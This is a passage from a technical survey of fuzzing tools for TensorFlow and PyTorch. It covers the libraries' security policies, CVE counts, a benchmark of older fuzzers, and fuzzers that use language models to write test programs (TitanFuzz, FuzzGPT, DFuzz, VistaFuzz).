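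TensorFlow's current policy is much narrower. It counts memory corruption in an operation as a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". Reporters should demonstrate the fault on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and explain who could exploit it and what they would gain. The policy also excludes cases where one model crashes a server that runs others, since a model can exhaust a server's resources in many other ways. Most of the 22 aborts would probably not qualify.

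The main reason for the change is that a TensorFlow model is a program. Someone who can make a victim run a model of their choice can already read files or send data over the network, so a memory error in a kernel adds little to what they can do. This is even clearer for someone who can write the victim's Python code.

The developers also point out that eager mode, the default in TensorFlow 2, skips some checks on tensor shapes. In this mode, TensorFlow runs each operation as soon as Python calls it. Otherwise, it assembles the whole computation first and makes the checks while doing so. The developers recommend against using eager mode to serve models to users, so a fuzzer that makes single calls in this mode may cause crashes that the checks would have prevented in a production system.

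PyTorch's security policy has also become longer and more restrictive. The version shipped with PyTorch 1.13.1, *Reporting Security Issues*, was only a few lines long and did not define a vulnerability. The version shipped with 2.6.0 has a section on using the library securely, which covers untrusted models, untrusted inputs, private data and distributed computing. PyTorch's developers state that none of these topics count as vulnerabilities, for the same reason, that models are programs. The policy has no explicit rule about functions that crash on bad arguments. Taken literally, the exclusion of untrusted inputs could cover even a harmful input to an ordinary model, although the developers also promise to investigate all legitimate reports.

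The number of reports may also matter, though neither policy mentions it. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) describes record use of GitHub's private reporting channel, which PyTorch's developers ask people to use. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (OpenSSF, 2026) offers advice to developers who risk being overwhelmed by AI-generated reports.

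Researchers have objected that people do not treat models as programs. In *AIModel Mutator Finding Vulnerabilities in TensorFlow*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Feng (2021) compared collections of downloadable models to app stores and argued that a malicious model can make even trivial library bugs dangerous. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, doubts that all users understand the risk of using someone else's model. Users may assume that a model loaded with a trusted library can only compute predictions.

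Christou and colleagues consider a different attacker, one who sends requests to a service that uses the library internally. Their example is IBM's Watson Discovery, a document search product. IBM has listed TensorFlow memory errors as vulnerabilities in the product, which an attacker could exploit with a specially crafted request.

This is the stronger objection, because such an attacker controls neither the model nor the code. The maintainers' argument works well when an attacker would have to write the faulty call, but less well when the program is benign and only the values come from outside, as with the vLLM server that passed users' tensors to a PyTorch operation. TensorFlow's current rule allows for such cases, but a Python program that crashes a single function does not show that any real service would pass on the harmful values. This must be shown separately for each defect, and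 IvySyn does not attempt it.

Native faults that no public call reaches are less disputed. Under TensorFlow's current policy they are not vulnerabilities, though they may still be worth fixing because a later release could expose them. Christou and colleagues wrote the Python step because a crash in C++ alone doesn't show whether any user could cause it.

### What the CVE counts measure

Christou and colleagues counted more than 280 CVEs for memory errors in TensorFlow in 2021 and 2022. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities*, a page that compiles public records, lists 432 since 2019. If the two counts are comparable, the other years account for only about 150. Public exploit code exists for 260 of the 432, but none are in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Their absence gives the maintainers' view some support, though attacks on private services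 may never become public.

The treatment of individual crashes has also varied. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* includes security advisories for crashes in single calls that TensorFlow's developers fixed in versions 2.11.1 and 2.12.0, such as a segmentation fault in `tf.raw_ops.Bincount`. But huntr, a website that pays for bug reports, lists an April 2024 report of a crash in `tf.nn.max_pool3d` as "informative". DocTer had earlier found a crash in the same function, which the developers fixed.

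Developers do not control all the CVEs for their software, because other organisations can assign them. NVD's *CVE-2025-2953 Detail* describes a crash in the PyTorch function `torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d` that an attacker could trigger only with local access to the machine. The entry is labelled "Disputed" and refers to the warning about unknown models in PyTorch's security policy.

Some CVEs describe mistakes in the user's own program. According to Corgea's *CVE-2025-63396*, PyTorch can crash or hang if a program starts the profiler, which measures running time, and never stops it. Others don't involve memory errors. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-201* (2025) records a CVE for a function that shifts a number's binary digits, because it returned wrong results for some out-of-range arguments.

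By contrast, PyTorch's developers accept reports about features they have described as safe. In their policy, they recommended a restricted mode for loading model files, which they said was secure to their knowledge. OSV's advisory *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw in that mode that could let a malicious file corrupt memory.

In December 2026, Debian, a Linux distribution, listed 39 PyTorch CVEs that affected or might affect at least one of its releases. Three had numbers from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 11 from 2026. Most of those from 2026 concern file loading, not kernels. Debian planned no security advisory of its own for most of the 39, and Debian's *CVE-2025-3000* calls one PyTorch memory error a "minor issue". Of the 25 CVEs from 2025, 9 still affected Debian's newest PyTorch package, including the disputed crash in `torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d`.

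## 2023: three fuzzers tested against bugs users had already reported

One way to measure how many bugs a fuzzer misses is to run it on old releases of a library, in which people have since found bugs, and count how many of those bugs it finds. Nima Shiri Harzevili, Hung Viet Pham and Song Wang did this with FreeFuzz, DeepREL and DocTer in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers*. Together, the three fuzzers found fewer than one in ten of the bugs in functions they had the data to test.

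### Collecting the bugs

The team started with GitHub bug reports for PyTorch and TensorFlow. A program picked out reports that had a bug label and contained phrases such as "buffer overflow", "wrong result" or "memory leak", which produced 2,459 reports for PyTorch and 334 for TensorFlow. Many were irrelevant, so the three researchers reviewed them separately, settled their disagreements in discussion, and kept 393 PyTorch bugs and 55 TensorFlow bugs. They added 179 bugs from TensorFlow's security advisories, which they did not check again because the developers had already confirmed them. The total was 627 bugs from 2020 to July 2022.

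The two libraries contributed different kinds of bug. In PyTorch, the most common symptom was an unexpected exception (119 bugs). Of the 234 TensorFlow bugs, 49 were failed internal assertions, 36 involved a null pointer and 30 were divisions by zero. These three kinds make up about half of the total, so the TensorFlow part of the benchmark is probably more informative about native code.

The team called a bug applicable to a fuzzer if the fuzzer's database included the faulty function. Of the 627 bugs, 257 were applicable to at least one of the three fuzzers, 201 in PyTorch and 56 in TensorFlow. For the other 370, or 59 percent, no fuzzer had a recorded call or a set of rules from which to make an input.

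DeepREL can borrow inputs for functions that have no recorded calls, but its benchmark score barely reflected this ability. The team used the same database for DeepREL as for FreeFuzz and counted the same 219 bugs as applicable to both, so the score excluded bugs in functions that DeepREL could have reached only with borrowed inputs.

### How many bugs the fuzzers found

For each bug, the team chose one affected release at random and ran the fuzzers on it. They then manually compared the fuzzers' error messages with those in the original reports and counted a match as a hit.

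| Fuzzer | Applicable bugs, PyTorch | Hits, PyTorch | Applicable bugs, TensorFlow | Hits, TensorFlow | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz | 176 | 8 | 43 | 2 | 4.6% |
| DeepREL | 176 | 7 | 43 | 1 | 3.7% |
| DocTer | 134 | 1 | 41 | 3 | 2.3% |

The team concluded that all three fuzzers missed 235 of the 257 applicable bugs, which means at least one fuzzer found each of the other 22. FreeFuzz found 10 bugs, DeepREL 8 and DocTer 4, which also adds up to 22. The 235 is therefore correct only if no two fuzzers found the same bug. That would be slightly surprising, since FreeFuzz and DeepREL start from the same inputs and change them by the same rules.

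At most 5 of the fuzzers' 22 hits can be duplicates. The team tested each bug on only one release, so two fuzzers can have found the same bug only if both had hits on the same release. On PyTorch 1.10.1, FreeFuzz had 7 hits and DeepREL had 4, so at most 4 can be duplicates. On TensorFlow 2.4.0, DeepREL had 1 and DocTer had 2, so at most 1 can be a duplicate. No other release had hits from more than one fuzzer. The fuzzers therefore found between 17 and 22 different bugs and missed between 235 and 240, or 91 to 93 percent.

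Few of these hits were crashes. FreeFuzz and DeepREL had nine hits on unexpected exceptions and four on inconsistent results, so at most nine hits by any fuzzer were crashes in native code.

### Why the fuzzers missed bugs

The team also assigned a cause to each miss. They analysed FreeFuzz and DeepREL together, because the two share their mutation rules, and DocTer separately. A bug that escaped both groups counts twice, so the causes add up to 367 misses, not 235. In most of these misses, the fuzzer never created the input or situation that exposes the fault. In others, the fuzzer's oracle could not recognise the fault.

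| Cause | FreeFuzz and DeepREL | DocTer | Total | Type of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific combination of inputs | 30 | 16 | 46 | No trigger |
| Other inputs the fuzzer could have made, such as empty tensors | 44 | 29 | 73 | No trigger |
| Chain of several calls | 23 | 17 | 40 | No trigger |
| Complex context, such as just-in-time compilation | 7 | 28 | 35 | No trigger |
| Other behaviour of the function | 11 | 14 | 25 | Probably no trigger |
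| Very large integer | 11 | 12 | 23 | No trigger |
| NaN | 3 | 3 | 6 | No trigger |
| Other unusual values | 9 | 8 | 17 | No trigger |
| Inconsistent result | 43 | 29 | 72 | No sign |
| Long running time | 9 | 7 | 16 | No sign |
| High memory use | 5 | 5 | 10 | No sign |
| Unclassified | 4 | 0 | 4 | Unknown |

By this count, 265 misses (72 percent) had no trigger and 98 (27 percent) had no sign.

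The first two rows cover 119 misses involving inputs that the fuzzers could have generated but did not. For example, a fault in `tf.raw_ops.ReverseSequence`, which reverses sequences within a batch, appeared only when the batch axis number did not fit the tensor's number of dimensions. A fuzzer that changes each argument independently produces such a mismatch only by luck. The team set each fuzzer to run 500 tests per function, and more tests would help. If one input in 1,000 triggers a fault, 500 random tests have a 39 percent chance of finding it, and 1,000 have a 63 percent chance.

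All three fuzzers test one function at a time, so more tests would not expose a bug that needs several calls. The vLLM flaw, for example, involved both creating a sparse tensor and using it. Testing either step alone with well-formed tensors would not have revealed the flaw.

Some faults depend on how a program runs a function. PyTorch's just-in-time compiler translates Python code into an optimised form before running it. One bug in the padding function `nn.functional.pad` made an internal assertion fail only when the function was called inside code that this compiler had processed. None of the fuzzers generated tests that called functions inside compiled code.

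The fuzzers could not produce very large integers because their preset values did not include any. When FreeFuzz or DeepREL applies its rule for changing an integer, it chooses from −1,024, −16, −1, 0, 1, 16 and 1,024. The largest signed 32-bit integer is about two million times 1,024. DocTer's list of boundary values includes zero and empty lists but no large numbers. TensorFlow's `tf.math.segment_max`, which returns the largest value in each numbered group of elements, crashed when a group number was so large that a calculation in the native code overflowed. IvySyn's pools did include very large values.

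None of the three fuzzers deliberately used NaN either. PyTorch's `torch.unique`, which returns the distinct values in a tensor, could give different results for two identical calls on a GPU if the tensor contained NaN. Generating a NaN might not have been enough to detect this fault, because each call finished normally. A fuzzer that compares results also needs a special rule for NaN, because NaN is unequal to itself and two matching NaNs would otherwise count as a difference.

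Inconsistent results caused the most misses, 72. DocTer cannot detect them. FreeFuzz and DeepREL can, but each can miss an error that affects both sides of its comparison, as happened with `tf.math.is_non_decreasing`. The team analysed these two fuzzers together, so the figures do not show whether DeepREL detected more of these faults by comparing related calls than FreeFuzz did by comparing CPU and GPU results. Some of the 72 may also belong in the "no trigger" category, because a fuzzer with an inadequate oracle may also have failed to generate the input that triggers the bug.

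Memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, require yet another kind of check. In one PyTorch bug, repeated calls to `torch.jit.trace`, which records a function's operations for the just-in-time compiler, used more and more memory. Each call could still finish normally, so a fuzzer would have had to measure memory use over many calls to catch the leak. The team recommended running a memory profiler alongside the tests.

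### What the benchmark could not measure

The benchmark excludes native-code bugs that no public function could trigger, so a complete list of causes would need a third category for them. IvySyn's 37 crashes in kernels that Python code cannot call directly are better evidence about such bugs.

The benchmark probably also contains too few silent memory errors, because a user who gets plausible numbers from an illegal read may never suspect a bug. The share of misses with no sign might therefore be higher among all of a library's defects than among the reported ones.

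The fuzzers also did not run under their best conditions. Following DeepREL's instructions, the team gave it 3 neighbours for each function and 1 round. In their main experiment, Deng and colleagues had used 10 neighbours, twice as many tests and up to 10 rounds. DocTer generated only inputs that violated its rules, although 13 of the 94 bugs in its own evaluation had appeared only with conforming inputs.

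DeepREL produced no tests for PyTorch 1.11.0, which had 50 of the bugs applicable to DeepREL, or for TensorFlow 2.6.0, which had another 12. The following table leaves out every release for which the results show no tests.

| Fuzzer | Applicable bugs on releases without tests | Remaining bugs | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz | 10 | 209 | 10 | 4.8% |
| DeepREL | 63 | 156 | 8 | 5.1% |
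| DocTer | 34 | 141 | 4 | 2.8% |

DeepREL moves slightly ahead of FreeFuzz, so the original ranking of the two is not reliable. But all three rates remain low, so runs without tests explain only a small part of the misses. Other runs produced suspiciously few tests. FreeFuzz generated only 59 to 79 tests on each of PyTorch 1.8.1, 1.9.0 and 1.9.1, which together had 29 applicable bugs, but more than 7,000 on PyTorch 1.10.1. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well the fuzzers run on library versions they were not designed for.

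The benchmark could include bugs that the fuzzers themselves had found, a different problem that may have made them look better than they were. To avoid this, the team stopped collecting bugs in July 2022, when DocTer appeared at a conference. But researchers usually report bugs before they publish. DeepREL's high-priority reports to PyTorch began in November 2021, and DocTer had found a TensorFlow vulnerability with a 2020 CVE number.

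The results fit this suspicion. Deng and colleagues had tested DeepREL on PyTorch 1.10. In the benchmark, it found 6 of the 59 applicable bugs on versions 1.10.0 and 1.10.1, but only 1 of 66 on the other PyTorch releases for which it produced tests. These numbers are small, and other differences between the releases could explain the gap. If the benchmark contains DeepREL's own bugs, its hit rate on bugs found by other people is even lower than 5 percent.

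This is consistent with the fuzzers' success at finding new bugs. Users mostly report faults that interrupt their work, while fuzzers try arguments that ordinary programs rarely use. Users and fuzzers can each find many bugs that the other misses, especially if the library contains a large number of them.

### Adding extreme values

As a first response, the team wrote a small extension, a corner-case generator, that replaces integers, floating-point numbers and strings in the fuzzers' tests with extreme values from the known bugs. Most of the examples are very large positive or negative numbers. For strings, it uses characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols.

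The extension helped FreeFuzz and DeepREL find 12 more bugs each and DocTer 14 more. In total, these were 17 different bugs: 9 that all three found, 3 that only FreeFuzz and DeepREL found, and 5 that only DocTer found. Large integers exposed 15 of them and unusual characters exposed the other 2.

The extension shows that a developer can widen a fuzzer's range with little effort, but it is a weak test of how many new bugs the method would find. The team took the extension's values from the same benchmark they tested it on. One of the listed values is the exact group number from the `segment_max` crash report. With large integers added, DocTer found 12 more bugs, the same number that the team had said it missed for lack of such integers. This is what one would expect if the extension simply replayed the known values. Even with the 17 additional bugs, the fuzzers missed at least 218 of the 257.

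### Orion: learning from past vulnerabilities

Orion uses past bugs more generally. In *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues studied 376 past vulnerability records and turned the causes they found into rules for generating new inputs. An earlier version of the paper used 447 records and had 18 rules, while the latest lists 13.

Of the 376 records, 278 came from TensorFlow's security advisories and 98 from PyTorch bug reports. The team used bug reports for PyTorch because PyTorch had only four CVEs at the time. They searched for wrong results and poor performance as well as memory errors, so they use "vulnerability" more broadly than either library's security policy does.

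Five of the rules create a mismatch between arguments. To give two tensors different shapes, Orion randomly adds or removes dimensions in the first and does the opposite to the second. If both tensors start with two dimensions, the first might end with three and the second with one. Another rule takes an integer that selects one of a tensor's axes and makes it too large for that tensor. Other rules give two lists different lengths, or make a list too long or too short for a tensor's number of dimensions.

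For example, a past advisory described a missing check in `tf.raw_ops.SparseTensorDenseAdd`, which adds a sparse tensor to an ordinary one. The native code did not verify that the sizes of several arguments matched. Orion applied the rule derived from this advisory to another TensorFlow function, which requires two tensors with two dimensions each. That function caused a segmentation fault when one of the tensors had three dimensions.

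The other eight rules mainly produce unusual values for individual arguments. They insert values such as zero, very large or negative numbers, NaN, Python's `None` and empty strings, or change a tensor's data type. Like FreeFuzz, Orion starts from recorded calls. It then applies the rules that suit each argument's type.

### What Orion found

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues ran Orion on TensorFlow 2.13.0 and PyTorch 1.13.1, both newer than the releases the rules came from. They reported 135 vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed 76, of which 69 were new, and had fixed 7 by the time of the paper.

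| | Reported | Confirmed | New | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, end-user APIs | 50 | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| TensorFlow, developer APIs | 47 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| PyTorch | 38 | 27 | 22 | 7 |
| Total | 135 | 76 | 69 | 7 |

Most of the confirmed bugs were of kinds that occur in native code. In TensorFlow, 21 of the 49 were segmentation faults, 12 were failed checks and 8 were "floating point exceptions". In PyTorch, 14 of the 27 were integer overflows.

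The simplest inputs triggered the most bugs. The rules that insert zero or a very large number accounted for 47 of the 76 confirmed bugs, and those that insert negative numbers for another 12. The rules for mismatched arguments, the more original part of Orion, found only 8 (11 percent), although mismatches had caused 114 of the 376 past vulnerabilities (30 percent). Developers may have added many of the missing checks since then, or Orion's rules may be too crude to produce the right mismatches.

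Orion has little chance of catching a wrong result that causes no other symptom, because it first looks for crashes and unexpected exceptions. The team also compared CPU and GPU results, but only for the 135 cases they reported.

### Comparison with the earlier fuzzers

The team also compared Orion with FreeFuzz, DeepREL and DocTer on older releases. The figures below cover only documented functions. The number in brackets is how many of the vulnerabilities no longer existed in TensorFlow 2.13.0 or PyTorch 1.13.1.

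| Release | FreeFuzz | DeepREL | DocTer | Orion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 2.3.0 | 31 (29) | 68 (8) | 68 (56) | 99 (91) |
| TensorFlow 2.4.0 | 90 (89) | 111 (23) | 53 (42) | 137 (124) |
| PyTorch 1.7.0 | 15 (10) | 20 (17) | 33 (32) | 38 (15) |
| PyTorch 1.8.0 | 11 (8) | 75 (74) | 31 (30) | 34 (12) |

According to the abstract, Orion found about 46 percent more vulnerabilities than DeepREL in TensorFlow and 90 percent more in PyTorch. These figures are for TensorFlow 2.3.0 and PyTorch 1.7.0. On PyTorch 1.8.0, DeepREL found more than twice as many vulnerabilities as Orion, and developers later fixed almost all of them. Orion's advantage in TensorFlow is more consistent, and developers also later fixed most of what it found there.

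Even the TensorFlow comparison favours Orion somewhat. To test fairly for new vulnerabilities, the team took Orion's rules from TensorFlow 2.3.0 to 2.10.0 and PyTorch 0.4.1 to 1.13.0, then tested later releases. But all four releases in this comparison fall within those ranges, so Orion was looking for bugs in some of the same software its rules came from, an advantage the other fuzzers didn't have. DeepREL again ran for only one round, this time with 5 neighbours.

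Shiri Harzevili and colleagues report smaller leads over two fuzzers that use language models to write tests, with 25 vulnerabilities against 22 in TensorFlow and 45 against 38 in PyTorch. These differences are too small to settle which approach is better. Incompatible software versions kept the researchers from running those two fuzzers, so they took the results from earlier work.

### End-user and developer APIs

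Orion also tests functions that the earlier fuzzers ignored. The team divides a library's Python functions into end-user APIs, the documented ones that most programs call, and developer APIs, which are in internal Python modules between the documented functions and the native code. TensorFlow keeps its developer APIs in modules under `tensorflow.python`, while in PyTorch their names begin with an underscore. Developer APIs usually have little documentation, so a fuzzer like DocTer has few rules to extract.

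For TensorFlow, Orion searches the source code of the internal modules for function names and works out how to import each function. It then wraps these functions in recording code and runs the library's own tests to collect inputs. It reached 2,824 of these internal functions, which it calls developer APIs, and 1,213 end-user APIs. DeepREL reached more end-user APIs (1,902), so Orion's total of 4,037 is larger only because it includes internal functions. The PyTorch total of 1,751 has no such breakdown, because the recording code for documented functions also worked for internal ones.

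As a baseline, the team ran an extended version of FreeFuzz on the developer APIs. It found 67 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow 2.3.0 and 60 in TensorFlow 2.4.0, while Orion found 146 and 120. The abstract gives the second increase, 100 percent, as a PyTorch result, but the detailed results list both releases under TensorFlow.

A crash that Orion causes in an internal function may be impossible to cause through the documented function that calls it, as with IvySyn's direct calls to bindings. The Orion team argues that attackers could exploit such faults through end-user APIs that depend on the internal code. This is possible, but Orion does not search for a documented call that passes the harmful arguments to the internal function. The count of 28 confirmed bugs in TensorFlow's developer APIs does not show how many an ordinary user could trigger.

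The counts also make the division look clearer than it is. The paper gives both an internal name and a public `tf.raw_ops` name for the function that crashed on tensors with different numbers of dimensions. Some of the crashes in developer APIs may therefore also be reachable through public APIs.

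## From late 2022: language models that write test programs

Many of the bugs that FreeFuzz, DeepREL and DocTer missed in the 2023 benchmark could be triggered only by several calls in a row or in a particular context, such as compiled code. A fuzzer that writes whole programs can create both conditions, but it must produce valid Python as well as tensors that every function in the program accepts.

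Large language models learn to predict text from huge collections that include public code, and GitHub alone held more than 400,000 projects that used TensorFlow or PyTorch. This code contains many working calls to these libraries, so a model trained on it can often write a valid call without a list of the function's rules.

### TitanFuzz: writing programs and filling gaps

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) introduced TitanFuzz, the first fuzzer to test deep learning libraries with programs written by language models. Yinlin Deng had also led the work on DeepREL. In TitanFuzz, OpenAI's code model Codex writes programs from start to finish, and InCoder fills gaps in existing programs, using the code on both sides of each gap.

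For each target function, TitanFuzz gives Codex the function's signature and asks it to import the library, create input data and call the function. It collects 25 of these seed programs. A seed for `torch.mm`, which multiplies matrices, might contain these lines:

```
A = torch.rand(50, 50)
B = torch.clone(A)
C = torch.mm(A, B)
```

TitanFuzz then replaces part of a seed with a placeholder, and InCoder writes new code there.

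| Part replaced | What can change in the example |
|---|---|
| Arguments of a call | Which matrices `torch.mm` multiplies |
| Space for another named argument | An option that the seed left at its default |
| Code before the target call | How the program creates A and B |
| Code after the target call | Further calls that use C |
| Name of a function | Which function receives A and B |

The last kind of change comes from DeepREL's idea that related functions can share inputs.

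Some kinds of change work better for some functions than for others, so TitanFuzz learns which to use more often. For each kind, it keeps counts of successes, S, and failures, F, both starting at 1. A valid program adds 1 to S, and an invalid one adds 1 to F. Before each mutation, TitanFuzz draws a random number for each kind of change from the distribution Beta(S, F), whose average is S / (S + F), and makes the kind of change with the highest number. Suppose replacing arguments has given 8 valid programs and 2 invalid ones, while replacing function names has given 2 valid and 8 invalid. The averages are then 9/12 = 0.75 and 3/12 = 0.25, so TitanFuzz will usually replace arguments but will still occasionally replace a function name.

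It also scores each program to decide which to mutate next:

score = D + U − R

D is the number of links in the longest chain of operations that use each other's results, U is the number of different library functions, and R counts repeated calls with the same inputs. The example has two links and three functions, so it scores 5. If InCoder adds a line that takes the logarithm of C, the score rises to 7. TitanFuzz picks from the ten highest-scoring programs, which steers it towards long chains of different calls.

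Finally, it runs every program on a CPU and a GPU, watches for crashes and compares all the variables, including intermediate results.

### What TitanFuzz found

TitanFuzz found 65 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. Developers confirmed 53, including 41 new ones, 8 of which they had fixed by the time of the paper. Among the confirmed bugs, 34 were wrong results and 19 were crashes. The earlier API-level fuzzers could find only 9 of the 53.

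Some of the bugs appeared only in a chain of calls. One PyTorch function returned ordinary numbers on a GPU where it should have returned NaN, but only if the program had just calculated its input with `torch.log`. When the same tensor was already in memory, the result was correct. Deng and colleagues traced the fault to a synchronization error.

Other bugs needed only one call, but to a function that no earlier fuzzer could test. For example, TensorFlow's `ParallelDynamicStitch` could read outside its memory on a CPU without raising an exception. FreeFuzz and DeepREL had no valid input for this rarely used function, but Codex could write one. TensorFlow's developers classed the bug as a security vulnerability.

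In a test on 100 functions per library, learning which mutations to prefer almost doubled the number of valid TensorFlow programs compared with choosing at random, from 2,612 to 5,173, but the programs ran only about 1 percent more lines of Python. In PyTorch, mutation as a whole added about 5 percent to the lines that the seeds had already run. The seeds alone revealed only 10 of the 53 confirmed bugs, so most of the bugs came from mutations that mainly ran the same Python code as the seeds, with different data or in a different order.

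### FuzzGPT: learning from old bug reports

A language model tends to write code like the most common code in its training data, and many library faults appear only in unusual code. To get more unusual programs, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers*, built FuzzGPT, which gives the model examples of code that exposed past bugs. They collected 1,750 snippets from PyTorch's bug reports and proposed fixes, and 633 from TensorFlow's. Codex labelled each snippet with the function at fault. In a sample of 100 PyTorch reports, 76 percent of the labels were correct.

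FuzzGPT has three versions. The default shows Codex six old bugs, each with a function name, a one-line description and the code. Codex then receives a new function name, describes a possible bug and writes a program to expose it. The second version gives Codex the first part of an old bug program and has it write the rest for a new function. The third trains an open model, CodeGen, on all the old bug programs for one library.

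| Version | Valid programs, PyTorch | Python lines covered, PyTorch | Valid programs, TensorFlow | Python lines covered, TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six examples | 27.4% | 31.2% | 17.4% | 54.4% |
| Part of an old program | 5.9% | 33.7% | 2.0% | 46.8% |
| Further training | 27.7% | 32.1% | 12.3% | 46.7% |

Completing old programs covered the most PyTorch code, even though 94 percent of the resulting programs were invalid. Some of the covered lines are probably error handling, which invalid programs run before they stop, so the high coverage is weak evidence that this version tested more kernels.

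The default version of FuzzGPT found 76 bugs in development versions of the two libraries. Developers confirmed 61, including 49 new ones, and rejected 9. When Deng and colleagues gave TitanFuzz the same oracles, it found 11 of the 49. Rerunning the old snippets found only 2, so FuzzGPT was doing much more than replaying known bugs. Thirty of the 49 involved calculating gradients, for which FuzzGPT has an additional check.

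Some of the new bugs still closely resembled old ones. PyTorch's `PixelShuffle`, which rearranges a tensor's elements into a larger image, crashed during gradient calculation if one of the tensor's dimensions had size zero. According to the paper, an old bug in its examples suggested this input, and the report it cites for that bug also describes a crash in `PixelShuffle`. PyTorch's developers gave the new bug high priority and fixed it immediately.

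The description step may have helped expose a TensorFlow fault in which a copy of an array shared memory with the original. Codex first wrote that copying might cause "a buffer sharing issue", then wrote a program that exposed the fault by changing the original. A program that only made the copy would not have revealed it.

Simply asking for odd programs was less effective. When the team told ChatGPT to use 50 PyTorch functions "in a very strange way", its valid programs used 181 different functions, compared with 102 when it wrote typical examples. But the share of valid programs fell from 55 to 36 percent, and line coverage hardly changed.

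### DFuzz: one function's checks as tests for another

Bug reports describe only faults that someone has noticed, but a library's source code also contains checks that developers wrote to keep out dangerous inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these checks in DFuzz, described in *Your Fix Is My Exploit*. They reasoned that if one function needs a check on a tensor or a list, another function that takes the same type of argument may need it too, and may lack it.

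For example, a pooling function in PyTorch's C++ code checks that its list of strides is not empty. DFuzz sends the function's header and checks to GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, and prompts it to identify the variables each check examines, their types and the input the check guards against. For this check, GPT-3.5 returns the condition that `stride_arg` should be empty. DFuzz replaces the variable's name with its type, giving "the List should be empty", a rule it can apply to any function that takes a list. In a trial, GPT-3.5 correctly identified the dangerous input for 70 of 73 checks.

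The checks in ATen, PyTorch's core tensor library, yielded 132 such edge cases. Some involve two arguments, such as a tensor whose last dimension is larger than another tensor's. To test a function, DFuzz prompts GPT-3.5 for an ordinary program that calls it. If the program fails, DFuzz sends the error message back to the model and requests another attempt. Once a program works, DFuzz prompts the model for versions of it that include the matching edge cases.

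DFuzz found 37 bugs, 10 in PyTorch 2.2.1 and 27 in TensorFlow 2.15. Developers had fixed 8 by the time of the paper and reproduced another 19. All 37 came from the edge cases and none from the ordinary programs. TensorFlow had more bugs even though every edge case came from PyTorch's code. Its total depends on how it handles errors, since 24 of the 27 bugs were aborts, most of which the library's current security policy would exclude.

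Zhang and colleagues report that 24 of the 37 bugs already existed in versions that TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT had tested. They infer that the two fuzzers missed these bugs, since developers would otherwise have fixed them. That assumption is not safe for TensorFlow, whose developers had fixed only 2 of TitanFuzz's 18 new bugs and none of FuzzGPT's 16 when those papers appeared. But the inference is more plausible because the team also searched for earlier reports of the bugs.

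DFuzz gets its ideas for tests from native code but runs them through Python calls, so it cannot test a kernel that Python cannot call. It will also miss dangerous cases that no PyTorch developer has written a check for.

### How much of the library the programs reach

The results for the three fuzzers and DeepREL all cover PyTorch 1.12 and TensorFlow 2.10 and use the same lists of functions. FuzzGPT's line coverage figures are for its default version.

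| Fuzzer | PyTorch functions (of 1,593) | TensorFlow functions (of 3,316) | Python lines, PyTorch | Python lines, TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepREL | 1,071 | 1,159 | 13.9% | 30.7% |
| TitanFuzz | 1,329 | 2,215 | 21.0% | 40.0% |
| FuzzGPT | 1,377 | 2,309 | 31.2% | 54.4% |
| DFuzz | 1,455 | 2,340 | Not reported | Not reported |

Language models nearly doubled the number of TensorFlow functions that fuzzers could cover. The gain in PyTorch was smaller because DeepREL had already covered two thirds of its functions. The additional functions explain only part of TitanFuzz's advantage. When Deng and colleagues restricted its seed programs to functions that DeepREL covered, the seeds still ran 17 percent more Python lines in PyTorch than DeepREL did, in less time.

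These percentages leave out native code. In *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries*, Duan, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) included C++ when they compared their own fuzzer, VistaFuzz, with TitanFuzz, FreeFuzz, DocTer and a simple baseline in which a language model writes the input generator directly. They ran all five on PyTorch 2.12 and TensorFlow 2.21. The following figures are for functions that all the tools supported, with 60 seconds for each.

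| Fuzzer | Python and C++ lines, PyTorch (370 functions) | Python and C++ lines, TensorFlow (489 functions) |
|---|---|---|
| TitanFuzz | 38,103 | 41,443 |
| VistaFuzz | 37,332 | 42,965 |
| DocTer | 34,861 | 40,142 |
| FreeFuzz | 34,638 | 37,734 |
| Direct generation | 28,659 | 32,117 |

TitanFuzz covered about 10 percent more lines than FreeFuzz on the same functions, so much of what language models added was the ability to call more functions. The low score for direct generation may also be due to the use of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model. A stronger model might write better generators.

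### VistaFuzz: using the model once per function

Like DocTer, VistaFuzz takes rules from the documentation, but it uses a language model to extract them. The model reads each function's documentation and signature once and fills in a fixed form with the types, shapes and permitted values. An ordinary program, not the model, then generates the tests. FlashFuzz, a coverage-guided fuzzer, also uses a language model before testing begins, to write its harnesses.

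The form can record three relations between arguments: two tensors must have the same shape, two tensors must have the same data type, or an axis number must fit a tensor's number of dimensions. FreeFuzz could not represent these relations. For PyTorch functions with at least one of them, 96.1 percent of VistaFuzz's calls passed the library's input checks, compared with 43.4 percent when Duan and colleagues turned the relations off.

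VistaFuzz looks for crashes and for infinite or NaN results that contradict the documentation. It found 74 problems in 12 Python libraries, of which developers confirmed 47 and fixed 38. All 16 problems in PyTorch and TensorFlow involved infinite or NaN results. In one, `torch.special.i0`, which computes a Bessel function, returned infinity for some large inputs whose true result fits in a 64-bit number. An intermediate exponential overflowed, as can happen with the textbook formula for `logaddexp`. Six other libraries, including TensorFlow and NumPy, had the same fault, so comparing the outputs of any two of these libraries would probably have missed it.

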